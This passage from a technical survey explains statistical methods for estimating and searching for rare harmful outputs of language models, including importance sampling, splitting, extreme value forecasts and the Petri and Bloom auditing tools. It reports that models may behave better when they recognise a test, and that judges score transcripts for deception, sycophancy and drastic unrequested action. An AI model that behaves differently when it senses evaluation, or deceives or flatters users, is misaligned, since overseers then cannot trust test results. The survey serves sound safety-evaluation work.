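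Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace this with a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. They reran the same benchmark and added their own method, which searches over internal states. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, their method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination did best because its estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest events. The input-space methods often returned zero for those events.

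The reversal matters because a developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept has reason to prefer a method that tends to overestimate, while a team that must investigate every alarm may not. The newer method samples from a fitted approximation of the model's internal states, which introduces its own error. Parulekar and Liu trace some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. The reference values are also uncertain, because an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

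### Making rare outputs more common

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied rare answers to fixed prompts. It used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, without the special wording people use to get round a model's refusals. Five small models each gave their most likely answer to every request, then answered it 10,000 times with normal randomness. A grading model decided which answers were harmful.

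| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of requests to which Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer rose from about five to about 232 as it answered each request more times. With few answers per request, it gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after about 1,000 answers per request it gave them to more. Which model is safer therefore depends partly on how often users repeat a request.

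The last column shows the share of requests for which at least one of 10,000 answers was flagged as harmful, not how often each request fails. A request with a failure probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in that many tries, so the 74.0% includes many requests that a user could repeat many times without getting a harmful answer. Repeated sampling also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader's real error rate is well below that, at least on Olmo's answers. If the grader made mistakes equally often on every model, they could explain at most about 18 percentage points of Llama's 74.0%.

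Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. In outline, they make a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, draw answers from the copy, and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it. They keep the copy close to the original, partly by blending the two models' token probabilities, and use a subset of the requests to choose the version of the copy whose failures best match the original's. The method needs access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator can't use it on a model that a company offers only through an online service.

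It matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The advantage was largest for rare behaviour, both here and in a second experiment where innocent but leading questions encouraged two of the models to flatter the user or make things up.

The comparison can't confirm the estimates for much rarer answers. At a probability of one in 10,000, the reference estimate from 10,000 plain samples has a relative standard error of 100%. The researchers also left out requests for which plain sampling found nothing. Some of their estimates are far smaller, down to five in a trillion, and no count of real failures supports them. A copy that misses one way of giving a harmful answer would produce an estimate that is tiny and looks precise, as the lopsided copy did in the password example.

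The researchers had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the refusals. Rephrasing often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the most effective rephrasing raised it from 0.02% to 45%. Even a precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to the same request in other words.

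Yang and colleagues tested much rarer but simpler events. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for concentrating on a few ways of doing so. The events were appearances of particular tokens in text from GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, for which they could calculate reliable reference probabilities down to one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation for training. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. This is imprecise by ordinary standards, but enough to distinguish one in ten million from one in a billion.

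Another method leaves the model unchanged and edits its answers. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start with a complete answer, cut it at a random point, and let the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favouring answers that score high on the property of interest. They repeat this while varying how strongly the rule favours high scores, then combine the results, a technique called umbrella sampling. They used it to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events with known probabilities, it found no examples of those rarer than about one in 100,000. They attribute this to the small edits, which seldom turn one kind of answer into a completely different one.

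### Splitting

Splitting methods reach a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If an event has a probability of one in a million, an evaluator may be able to define six stages on the way to it, each of which a tenth of the samples from the previous stage reach:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

With 1,000 samples per stage, each factor of 0.1 has a relative standard error of 9.5%. If the errors are independent, the product of the six factors has a relative standard error of about 23% (√6 × 9.5%) after 6,000 samples. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million samples to match that. Real gains are smaller because samples at the later stages descend from a few survivors and resemble one another.

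Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply splitting to inputs in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their method needs only prompts and responses. One behaviour they study is excessively long output. They run 1,000 random prompts, keep the 10% that produce the longest responses, create variations on those prompts, and repeat. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the length cut-offs in the three rounds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About 33.5% of the final set reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimated rate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. This took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with the same number would have found about one case. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimated rate was 1.3%.

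The researchers use a smaller model to help generate the prompts, which are random strings of 40 tokens, so neither figure is a rate in real use. Using a different model to generate the prompts changes the estimates drastically, from 54.5% to 0.93% for one Nvidia model. The figures are useful for comparing models on the same set of prompts. The estimates agreed with plain sampling in the four cases that the researchers checked, but the researchers don't claim that they are accurate for much rarer events.

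Splitting also works on outputs, since a model writes an answer one token at a time. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt a method that physicists developed in the 1990s to simulate molecules:

1. The evaluator starts N answers to the same prompt and gives each a weight of 1/N.
2. The original model extends every answer by a fixed number of tokens.
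3. The evaluator groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare event.
4. Each group gets about the same number of places. The evaluator fills them by drawing from the group's partial answers in proportion to their weights, so some are copied and others dropped. The group's total weight stays the same, divided equally among its new members.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the answers are complete. The estimate is the total weight of those that show the event.

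Suppose there are eight partial answers, each with a weight of 1/8, and only one looks dangerous. After step 4, four copies of that one each have a weight of 1/32, and four ordinary answers each have 7/32. If one of the dangerous copies ends in a failure and nothing else does, the estimate is 1/32, or about 3%. With plain sampling, the dangerous beginning would have been continued only once, and the estimate would have been either 0 or 12.5%.

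The estimate is unbiased no matter how the evaluator groups the answers, because the original model writes every token and no group gains or loses weight. Bad grouping does make the estimate less precise. The next table shows this loss of precision for toxic stories from a small story-writing model, with 14,336 samples per run and 40 runs per method. Estimates and spreads (standard deviations between runs) are per 100,000 stories, and the reference rate is 1.24. The last column divides the variance of plain sampling by that of the method, so a figure below 1 means plain sampling is better.

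| Method | Average estimate | Spread | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by internal activity, then by toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouped at random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.72 | 0.62 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 0.47 |

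The paper gives no efficiency for the last two methods, which both use a proposal distribution, so the figures shown for them come from applying the same calculation to their spreads. Grouping by the toxicity score alone probably fails because the opening words of a story seldom reveal whether it will turn toxic, while the model's internal activity can contain earlier signs. Even the best version only doubles the efficiency of plain sampling here, and its spread is larger than the rate being estimated, so a single run can easily be wrong by more than 100%.

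The researchers also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers, using five runs of 1,024 samples for each of three requests. For the two requests with rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, the estimates varied between runs about as much as they would with plain sampling, or slightly more. For the request with a rate of 0.25%, they varied less than half as much as they would with plain sampling. Five runs are too few to measure this variation well, but the pattern is plausible, since splitting helps little when failures are already fairly common.

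Weighted Ensemble's clearest advantage appeared when the definition of a failure changed. In another test with the story-writing model, the researchers lowered the toxicity score that counts as a failure, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000, and reused their existing samples to estimate the new rate. The two proposal-based methods gave estimates of 11.3 and 12.1, about 60% too low, because their proposals concentrated on the most toxic stories and seldom produced the milder ones that had become failures. The versions of Weighted Ensemble gave estimates between 28.5 and 33.0. Anyone who uses importance sampling and later broadens the definition of a failure should build a new proposal and draw new samples.

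### Forecasting beyond the tests

Even with precise estimates for individual prompts, we don't know how bad the worst prompt will be among the millions that users send. Jones and colleagues forecast this from a much smaller test set. They start with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Unlike a single pass or fail result, this probability shows how close a prompt came to causing a failure, even if no failure occurred.

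The forecast uses extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample gets bigger. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. For many distributions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are:

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

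The evaluator fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends the line.

As a simplified example, suppose a test of 1,000 queries finds that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two thirds of its earlier value. A straight line in ψ means −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

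| Number of queries | −ln p | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The last three rows are forecasts that depend heavily on a few observations. If the worst query in the test had a probability of one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 18% instead of 1.7%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

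Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, as in the table. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries with a probability above some threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the line in the example gives about one query in 2.6 million. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one failure occurs when the model answers each of n queries once:

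1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The probability of at least one failure can be high even if no single query is likely to cause one. With 100,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, it is 63%.

To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using four Claude models from 2024 or earlier, they predicted the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 from tests of 100 to 1,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to −ln p for all the test queries, was too low 72% of the time. Ordinary queries determine the shape of its curve, although the risk depends on the worst ones. The gap between the methods was larger for behaviour frequency, where the straight-line forecasts missed by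 a factor of about six or seven on average and the log-normal ones by a factor of at least 2,000.

The worst-query forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer who sees a forecast of one in a million should allow for the real possibility that the worst query will be far more dangerous than forecast.

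Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate without generating any answers. A model can reveal the same information in many other sentences, so this probability is only a rough measure of the risk. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each one for a telling keyword. The highest probabilities still often followed a line. The forecasts were right in three quarters of cases about whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%.

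The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Attackers who learn from their failures and customers who find new uses for a model both break this assumption. Even without such changes, the line can miss a separate type of failure. If one query in a million contains a phrase that makes the model fail every time, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly not include it, so the ten highest scores won't reflect it. The researchers also checked forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many queries as they tested, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use means forecasting for a million times as many.

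Angell and colleagues improve one part of this procedure. Importance sampling lets them estimate the probability of any answer that the grader considers harmful, so they don't have to rely on one chosen sentence. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of test queries exceed the threshold, 100 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The researchers pooled the 7,725 rephrased requests from their earlier experiment, used a random 30% to estimate F, and accurately predicted the worst risk among the other 70% at several thresholds. But with 25 versions of each request, a random split puts versions of nearly every request in both groups. The result therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of familiar requests, but not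 how well it would do with requests of a new kind.

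## Searching for failures and deciding when to stop

Someone who only needs examples of failure can spend the whole testing budget where failures seem likely, using each result to choose the next test. When the tests stop turning up new failures, it is hard to tell whether none are left or the tester is looking in the wrong places.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a method of searching for the input with the highest score when each test takes a lot of time or money. In a safety test, the score measures how badly the model behaved.

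1. The evaluator runs a few tests spread over the possible scenarios and records their scores.
2. The evaluator fits a surrogate model to the scores, usually a Gaussian process. This predicts a score for every untested scenario, with an uncertainty that grows with the distance from the tested ones.
3. An acquisition function combines the two numbers. A common one is the upper confidence bound, which is the predicted score plus κ times the uncertainty. A small κ favours scenarios that already look bad, and a large κ favours unexplored ones.
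4. The evaluator tests the scenario with the highest value, adds the result and returns to step 2.

Suppose a user presses the office agent to make an improper payment, with a pressure level from 0 to 10, and a grader scores the agent's behaviour from 0 (harmless) to 10 (very bad). The agent has scored 1 at level 2 and 5 at level 5. Before any tests, the surrogate has an expected score of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 at every level, and scores at levels d apart have correlation e^(−d²/8). The table uses κ = 2 and rounds each figure separately.

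| Level | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Value | Predicted score after level 7 scores 9 | Uncertainty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 0.3 | 8.1 |
| 7 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 7.8 | tested | | |
| 8 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 0.8 | 10.2 |
| 9 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 8.9 |

Level 6 has the highest predicted score, but the search picks level 7, whose predicted score is nearly as high and much less certain. When level 7 scores 9, the search moves to level 8. Unlike active testing, Bayesian optimisation always takes the top-ranked scenario, so the evaluator has no selection probabilities to use in estimating a failure rate from the results.

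The habit of testing next to the last bad result is also why plain optimisation keeps returning variants of one failure. A test problem in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) makes this easy to see. An artificial system with two inputs fails whenever

(x₁² + x₂ − 11)² + (x₁ + x₂² − 7)² ≤ 15

The left side can't fall below zero, and it equals zero at four points, one of which is (3, 2). These four points lie in three separate failure regions. A search for the worst case may stop at any one of them, since no other input is worse, without ever entering the other two regions. Similarly, a search on a language model may find a hundred rewordings of the same request and miss other kinds of failure.

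### Level-set estimation

An evaluator may care less about the worst scenario than about where failures begin. Shekhar and Javidi (2019) formalize this problem in *Multiscale Gaussian Process Level Set Estimation*. The aim is to use at most n noisy tests of an unknown function f to find the set of inputs where f is at least some threshold τ. The errors are the inputs that the estimated set wrongly includes or leaves out.

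The surrogate can be the same Gaussian process, but the acquisition function changes. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses the Straddle score,

|m − 0.5| − κσ

where m is the predicted chance of failure and σ is its uncertainty. The evaluator tests the point with the lowest score. Take three scenarios and κ = 1:

| Scenario | Predicted chance of failure | Uncertainty | Upper confidence bound | Straddle score |
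|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

A search for the worst case tests A. Level-set estimation skips A, because A almost certainly fails, and tests C, because it is least clear which side of the boundary C is on. The paper's method also picks a point uniformly at random with a fixed probability γ, so that the search doesn't use all its tests on the first stretch of boundary it finds.

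The paper then uses the mapped region for importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the tests and weights the results to correct for this. On a logarithmic plot, the estimate's error fell with a slope of about −1, compared with about −0.5 for plain sampling. At those slopes, running a hundred times as many tests cuts the error by a factor of 100 instead of ten. But the paper draws one convex shape around all the failures it predicts. In the artificial system above, a convex shape enclosing all three failure regions would also enclose the point (0, 0), where the system passes easily. The paper suggests clustering scattered failures and drawing a shape around each cluster.

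An evaluator making a safety claim can refuse to call a region safe until the uncertainty is small. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) counts a point as acceptable only if its predicted value plus β times the uncertainty is below the limit. If the limit is 5% and β is 1.645, which corresponds to 95% confidence, a predicted failure rate of 2% passes with an uncertainty of 1 point, because the sum is 3.6%, but doesn't pass with an uncertainty of 3 points, because the sum is 6.9%. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) applies the same idea to the errors a perception system can make without causing an accident. Both papers choose tests by maximum improvement in level-set estimation, which favours the test expected to add most to the region the evaluator can classify with confidence.

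All these methods work on a handful of numerical inputs. For free text, the evaluator has to supply a measure of distance between scenarios, such as one based on embeddings. Embedding distance mostly reflects differences in subject matter.

### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search addresses repeated variants by keeping the worst case in each cell of a grid of scenario features, rather than a single worst case overall. For the office agent, the grid could cross four user roles with four kinds of oversight, giving 16 cells.

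1. The evaluator runs some initial scenarios, places each in the cell that matches its features, and keeps only the highest-scoring one in each cell.
2. A program picks an occupied cell and makes an altered copy of its scenario, for example with a different user or a different task.
3. The evaluator runs the copy and scores the agent's behaviour.
4. If the copy's cell is empty, or its score is higher than that of the scenario already there, the copy takes the cell. Otherwise the program discards it.
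5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the budget runs out.

The search keeps at most one of a hundred rewordings of the same failure, but it keeps a mild failure if its cell is empty. Altering a scenario from one cell can also produce a useful scenario for another. For example, a scenario that works against an agent with an automatic monitor may, with small changes, work against one with no oversight.

The grid has to be small because every added feature multiplies the number of cells, so the evaluator has to decide which two or three differences matter. Even then, if two unrelated failures fall in the same cell, the search keeps only one. Chance also makes the model look worse in the finished grid than it is. If every scenario in a cell has a 10% chance of producing a failure, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 single runs will fail, and the search keeps that scenario. Rerunning each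 surviving scenario several times shows whether it fails reliably or failed by chance.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) looks for varied failures without using a fixed grid. It defines a failure mode as a recurring pattern of failures with a common cause, and it chooses tests to find as many different patterns as possible within a fixed number of steps. *CART* (2026), an automated testing method, begins with broad coverage, follows weaknesses as they appear and varies the later tests so that they aren't rewordings of one another. On every tested model with a baseline for comparison, it found more failures and a higher average risk than rerunning a fixed list of starting prompts. The difference was largest for agents, whose failures may occur in a tool call or a changed file and not in the final answer. However, a fixed list is a weak baseline because its tests don't change in response to results. According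 to the paper, the results also don't estimate failure rates in deployment.

### Scenarios that another AI writes and adapts

Scenarios for an AI agent are long and interactive, so choosing a starting prompt settles only part of the test. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) uses an auditor model to choose the rest. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which briefly describes a situation and what to look for. The auditor then plays the user, writes the tested model's system prompt and invents the results of any tools the tested model calls. If an approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for behaviors such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

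The first version of Petri had 111 seed instructions, which Anthropic ran on 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more and ran all 181 with two auditors, producing 362 transcripts for each tested model. Three judges scored each transcript. The resulting 1,086 scores per model come from only 181 situations, so they carry less information than 1,086 separate tests would.

Much of the work on the second version went into realism, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that sends back implausible messages before the tested model sees them. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of a test by a median of 47%. But they also weakened the search by making opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. Some models missed these opportunities, which lowered the scores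 for taking drastic action without being asked, so a lower score can reflect a missed opportunity rather than better behaviour.

Later in 2026, Anthropic released a third version and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools. An add-on called Dish can now run tests with the system prompt and surrounding software the model has in real use. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current tool has more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions and allows up to 30 turns per conversation.

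Bloom, a companion tool, starts from one behaviour instead of a broad set of situations. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. A model studies a description of the behaviour, invents scenarios likely to produce it, acts them out with the tested model, and scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues published rates for four behaviours on 16 models, using three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. The third version of Petri includes Bloom.

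### What the scores can't be read as

Anthropic states that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparison, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds could bring out the behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". For example, suppose 20 of the original 111 seeds tempt a model to deceive its user, and it does so in ten of them, or 9.0% of the total. Adding 70 seeds on other subjects would lower the figure to 5.5%, even though the model hasn't changed.

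Rollback, in which the auditor abandons one branch of a conversation and tries another, raises the share of transcripts that contain a failure. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* explains that the judge reads every branch, including the abandoned ones. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a failure and the auditor makes ten independent attempts, about 40% of transcripts will contain at least one. The guide advises users to look first at the scores for the audit itself, such as whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario, and to compare runs only if they used the same scoring rules.

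Gupta and colleagues present Bloom, a tool that measures how often a behaviour appears in the scenarios it generates. The model that acts out these scenarios tries to bring the behaviour out, and it ends the conversation when it succeeds or runs out of turns. The elicitation rate is therefore the success rate of a particular search, and it changes with the model doing the searching. In one experiment, the tested model had instructions to become steadily more enthusiastic. With most models acting out the scenarios, its average score was about 6 points higher than the normal model's, but with GPT-5 it was 1 point higher.

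Even the ranking of models depends partly on these settings. Gupta and colleagues used Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement, to measure how well rankings agreed across settings. For a test of whether models favour themselves as judges, W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, 0.63 when they varied conversation length, and 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluating model reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every configuration, so that result is more reliable than the order of the other models. Gupta and colleagues ask users to publish the full configuration with any result, as does Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*.

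### Building tasks that break an explanation

Researchers can also search for tasks on which an explanation of behaviour fails. Godara, Callaway and Mattar (2026), in *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem*, did this with people instead of AI systems. Their participants tried to predict the next item in a sequence of 50 zeros and ones. A hidden process with two states generated each sequence. Four numbers between 0 and 1 set how often the process switched states and how often each state produced a one, so there are infinitely many possible tasks.

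The researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate the choices of 100 people on one simple task, in which each item was independent of the last. They then searched for the task on which the network did worst compared with an ideal learner, a program that works out the hidden process as it goes along. If people do well on that task, the network must be missing something about how they think. The researchers had 100 new people perform the task, retrained the network on all the data, and searched again.

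The first task the search selected alternated almost perfectly between zeros and ones, a pattern that people would miss if they only counted how often each digit appears. Later tasks had long stable periods with rare switches, or showed one digit nearly all the time. On every selected task, people did better than the current network had predicted. After six rounds, including the starting task, the search had begun to return tasks much like earlier ones.

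For comparison, the researchers drew eight tasks uniformly at random and formed ten sets of five, each with the same starting task. In all, 1,400 people took part, 100 per task. For each task outside a network's training data, the researchers measured how much worse the network predicted people's choices than the best network available for that task. They then took each network's largest shortfall. It was smaller for networks trained on the selected tasks than for those trained on random tasks, at every number of tasks. On two further sequences, the network trained on the starting task and five selected tasks also followed people's choices more closely than one trained on the starting task and all eight random tasks. Random tasks were often nearly unpredictable, so different strategies produced much the same results on them.

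The comparison somewhat favours the search, because the random-task networks were judged partly on the five tasks the search had selected for being difficult, and a worst-case measure gives those tasks great weight. The researchers also chose the two further sequences partly by hand and ran the search only once. Still, the principle applies to any tested system whose behaviour has competing explanations. If an agent refuses a fraudulent payment, it may have understood the fraud or merely reacted to a suspicious word. Testing it on a fraudulent request without the word and an honest request with it will separate the two explanations, while a thousand random requests may not.

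### Good-Turing stopping

An evaluator who is collecting kinds of failure eventually finds fewer new ones. Ecologists have the same experience when they collect species, and Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought their statistics to software testing. The most useful tool is an estimate published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953. If n random tests have revealed f₁ kinds of failure exactly once each, then

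chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ f₁/n

Suppose 2,000 random tests reveal 30 kinds of failure, six of which appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next random test will reveal a new kind is 6/2,000, or 0.3%, and the formula doesn't use the counts for the other 24 kinds.

This works because any of the 2,000 tests could have come last, and the last test would have shown a new kind of failure only if no other test showed that kind. That is true of six tests. If kind i occurs in a fraction pᵢ of tests, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in n tests is Σ npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that a test shows a kind that did not appear in the n − 1 earlier tests.

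If the tests represent real use, an estimate of 0.3% still means that failures of kinds nobody has yet seen would occur about 3,000 times in a million uses. The estimate is rough because it is based on only six kinds of failure, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 0.65%. The estimate also depends on how finely a reviewer divides failures into kinds. A reviewer who files the six rare cases under existing headings gets an estimate of zero.

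Counting kinds of failure gives too high an estimate if one test can show several at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example from software testing, where the kinds are pieces of program code that a test reaches. One unusual test reaches about a thousand new pieces, so after 100 tests the formula gives a probability of 10.21, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reach at least one piece seen only once. There are three, so their estimate is 3%. Likewise, if the six rare failures came from four transcripts, the estimate should be 4/2,000, or 0.2%.

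Software testers count the code their tests reach instead of failures because they often find no failures, and the formula would then give zero. Finding a new bug means doing something new, so the chance of reaching new code is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug, provided that bugs are among the things counted as new. A language model has no comparable list of code branches. An evaluator who has found no failures can use the rule of three, or count kinds of behaviour instead of kinds of failure.

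The original formula also assumes that the sample size is fixed in advance, although people use it to decide when to stop testing. For decisions about whether to release a model, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an alternative that stays valid no matter when the evaluator stops.

### Why adaptive search breaks the estimate

Good-Turing assumes that every test comes from the same distribution. A search that uses earlier results to choose later tests breaks this assumption. Suppose the evaluator follows the 2,000 random tests with ten variants of each of the six rare failures, and most variants fail in the same way as the original. Every kind of failure found so far has now occurred more than once, so the estimate drops from 0.3% to 0/2,060, or zero, even though the evaluator has learned nothing about the kinds still unseen.

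Fuzzing, which tests software with enormous numbers of machine-generated inputs, provides the best evidence on how large this error can be. A greybox fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reaches. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer saves it and makes altered copies, so each discovery changes which inputs come next. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, gives an example of a stopping rule testers would like to use, which is to end a run when it covers fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes.

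Böhme (2018) tested the ecologists' estimators on six programs, using 8.2 months of computing time in total, and reported fairly low bias even though the fuzzer was adaptive. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators that assume unchanging random inputs systematically and substantially underestimated residual risk, the chance that the next input reveals an error after a run has found none. An engineer who stopped when the estimate looked acceptable might have needed a run orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk. The researchers call the cause adaptive bias. The chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer builds on its discoveries, but the estimators assume that it stays the same.

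Correcting for this is possible but imprecise. Lee and Böhme tested three estimators on 24-hour greybox runs of eight programs, comparing the estimates with the measured chance that an input reaches new code.

| Estimator | Average error | Smallest error on any program | Largest error on any program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 2,600 times too low | 100 times too low | 195,000 times too low |
| Mean local | 71 times too high | 13 times too high | 740 times too high |
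| Mean local, counting tests instead of code | 33 times too high | 2 times too high | 680 times too high |

The averages are geometric. The last two estimators are cautious, which leads to long and unnecessary testing. All three rely on the fuzzer's records of which earlier input each new input came from and what code the new input reached, and a conversation between an auditor and a tested model leaves no such record.

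A simpler solution is to separate the search from the estimate. The evaluator runs the adaptive search first and lists every kind of failure it finds, then draws fresh random tests from the target distribution and counts how many reveal a kind of failure not on the list. If none of 1,000 such tests does, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate of unlisted failures. Bias in the search doesn't invalidate this bound, because the list is complete before the random tests begin.

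### When the search finds nothing

One confirmed failure proves that the model can fail in that way, however oddly the evaluator found it. A person should read the transcript to confirm it, since the judge may have been wrong or the scenario incoherent. A search that finds no failures proves much less. Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor's argument that even a year of fuzzing without finding a bug doesn't justify any confidence that no bug exists.

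A search that finds nothing can lower the estimated chance that a model has certain flaws, if the evaluator knows how often the search finds them when they are there. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has some flaw. If the search finds 80% of planted flaws of that type, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.2 × 0.2/(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8), or about 5%. If it finds only 30% of them, the chance falls only to about 15%. The evaluator can't do this calculation if nobody has tried the search on planted flaws.

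Gupta and colleagues ran such a check on Bloom. They used system prompts to give models ten quirks, such as flattery or defending the feelings of inanimate objects. They hid these prompts from the models that acted out and judged the conversations. With 50 conversations per test, Bloom clearly separated nine of the ten altered models from their normal versions. The tenth quirk was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the normal model promoted itself just as much. Developers can also check tests against known failures. Anthropic recommends trying new Petri seeds on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily, to see whether a seed can bring out the behaviour.

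These checks cover only failures like the planted ones. Bloom's search used a description of each quirk, and a quirk written into the system prompt is active in every conversation. Finding nine of them is weak evidence that the same search would find a flaw nobody has described, or one that appears only under rare conditions. To learn whether it would, an evaluator has to plant failures that are equally rare and withhold the description from whoever runs the search.

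## Wrong conclusions from how the tests were chosen

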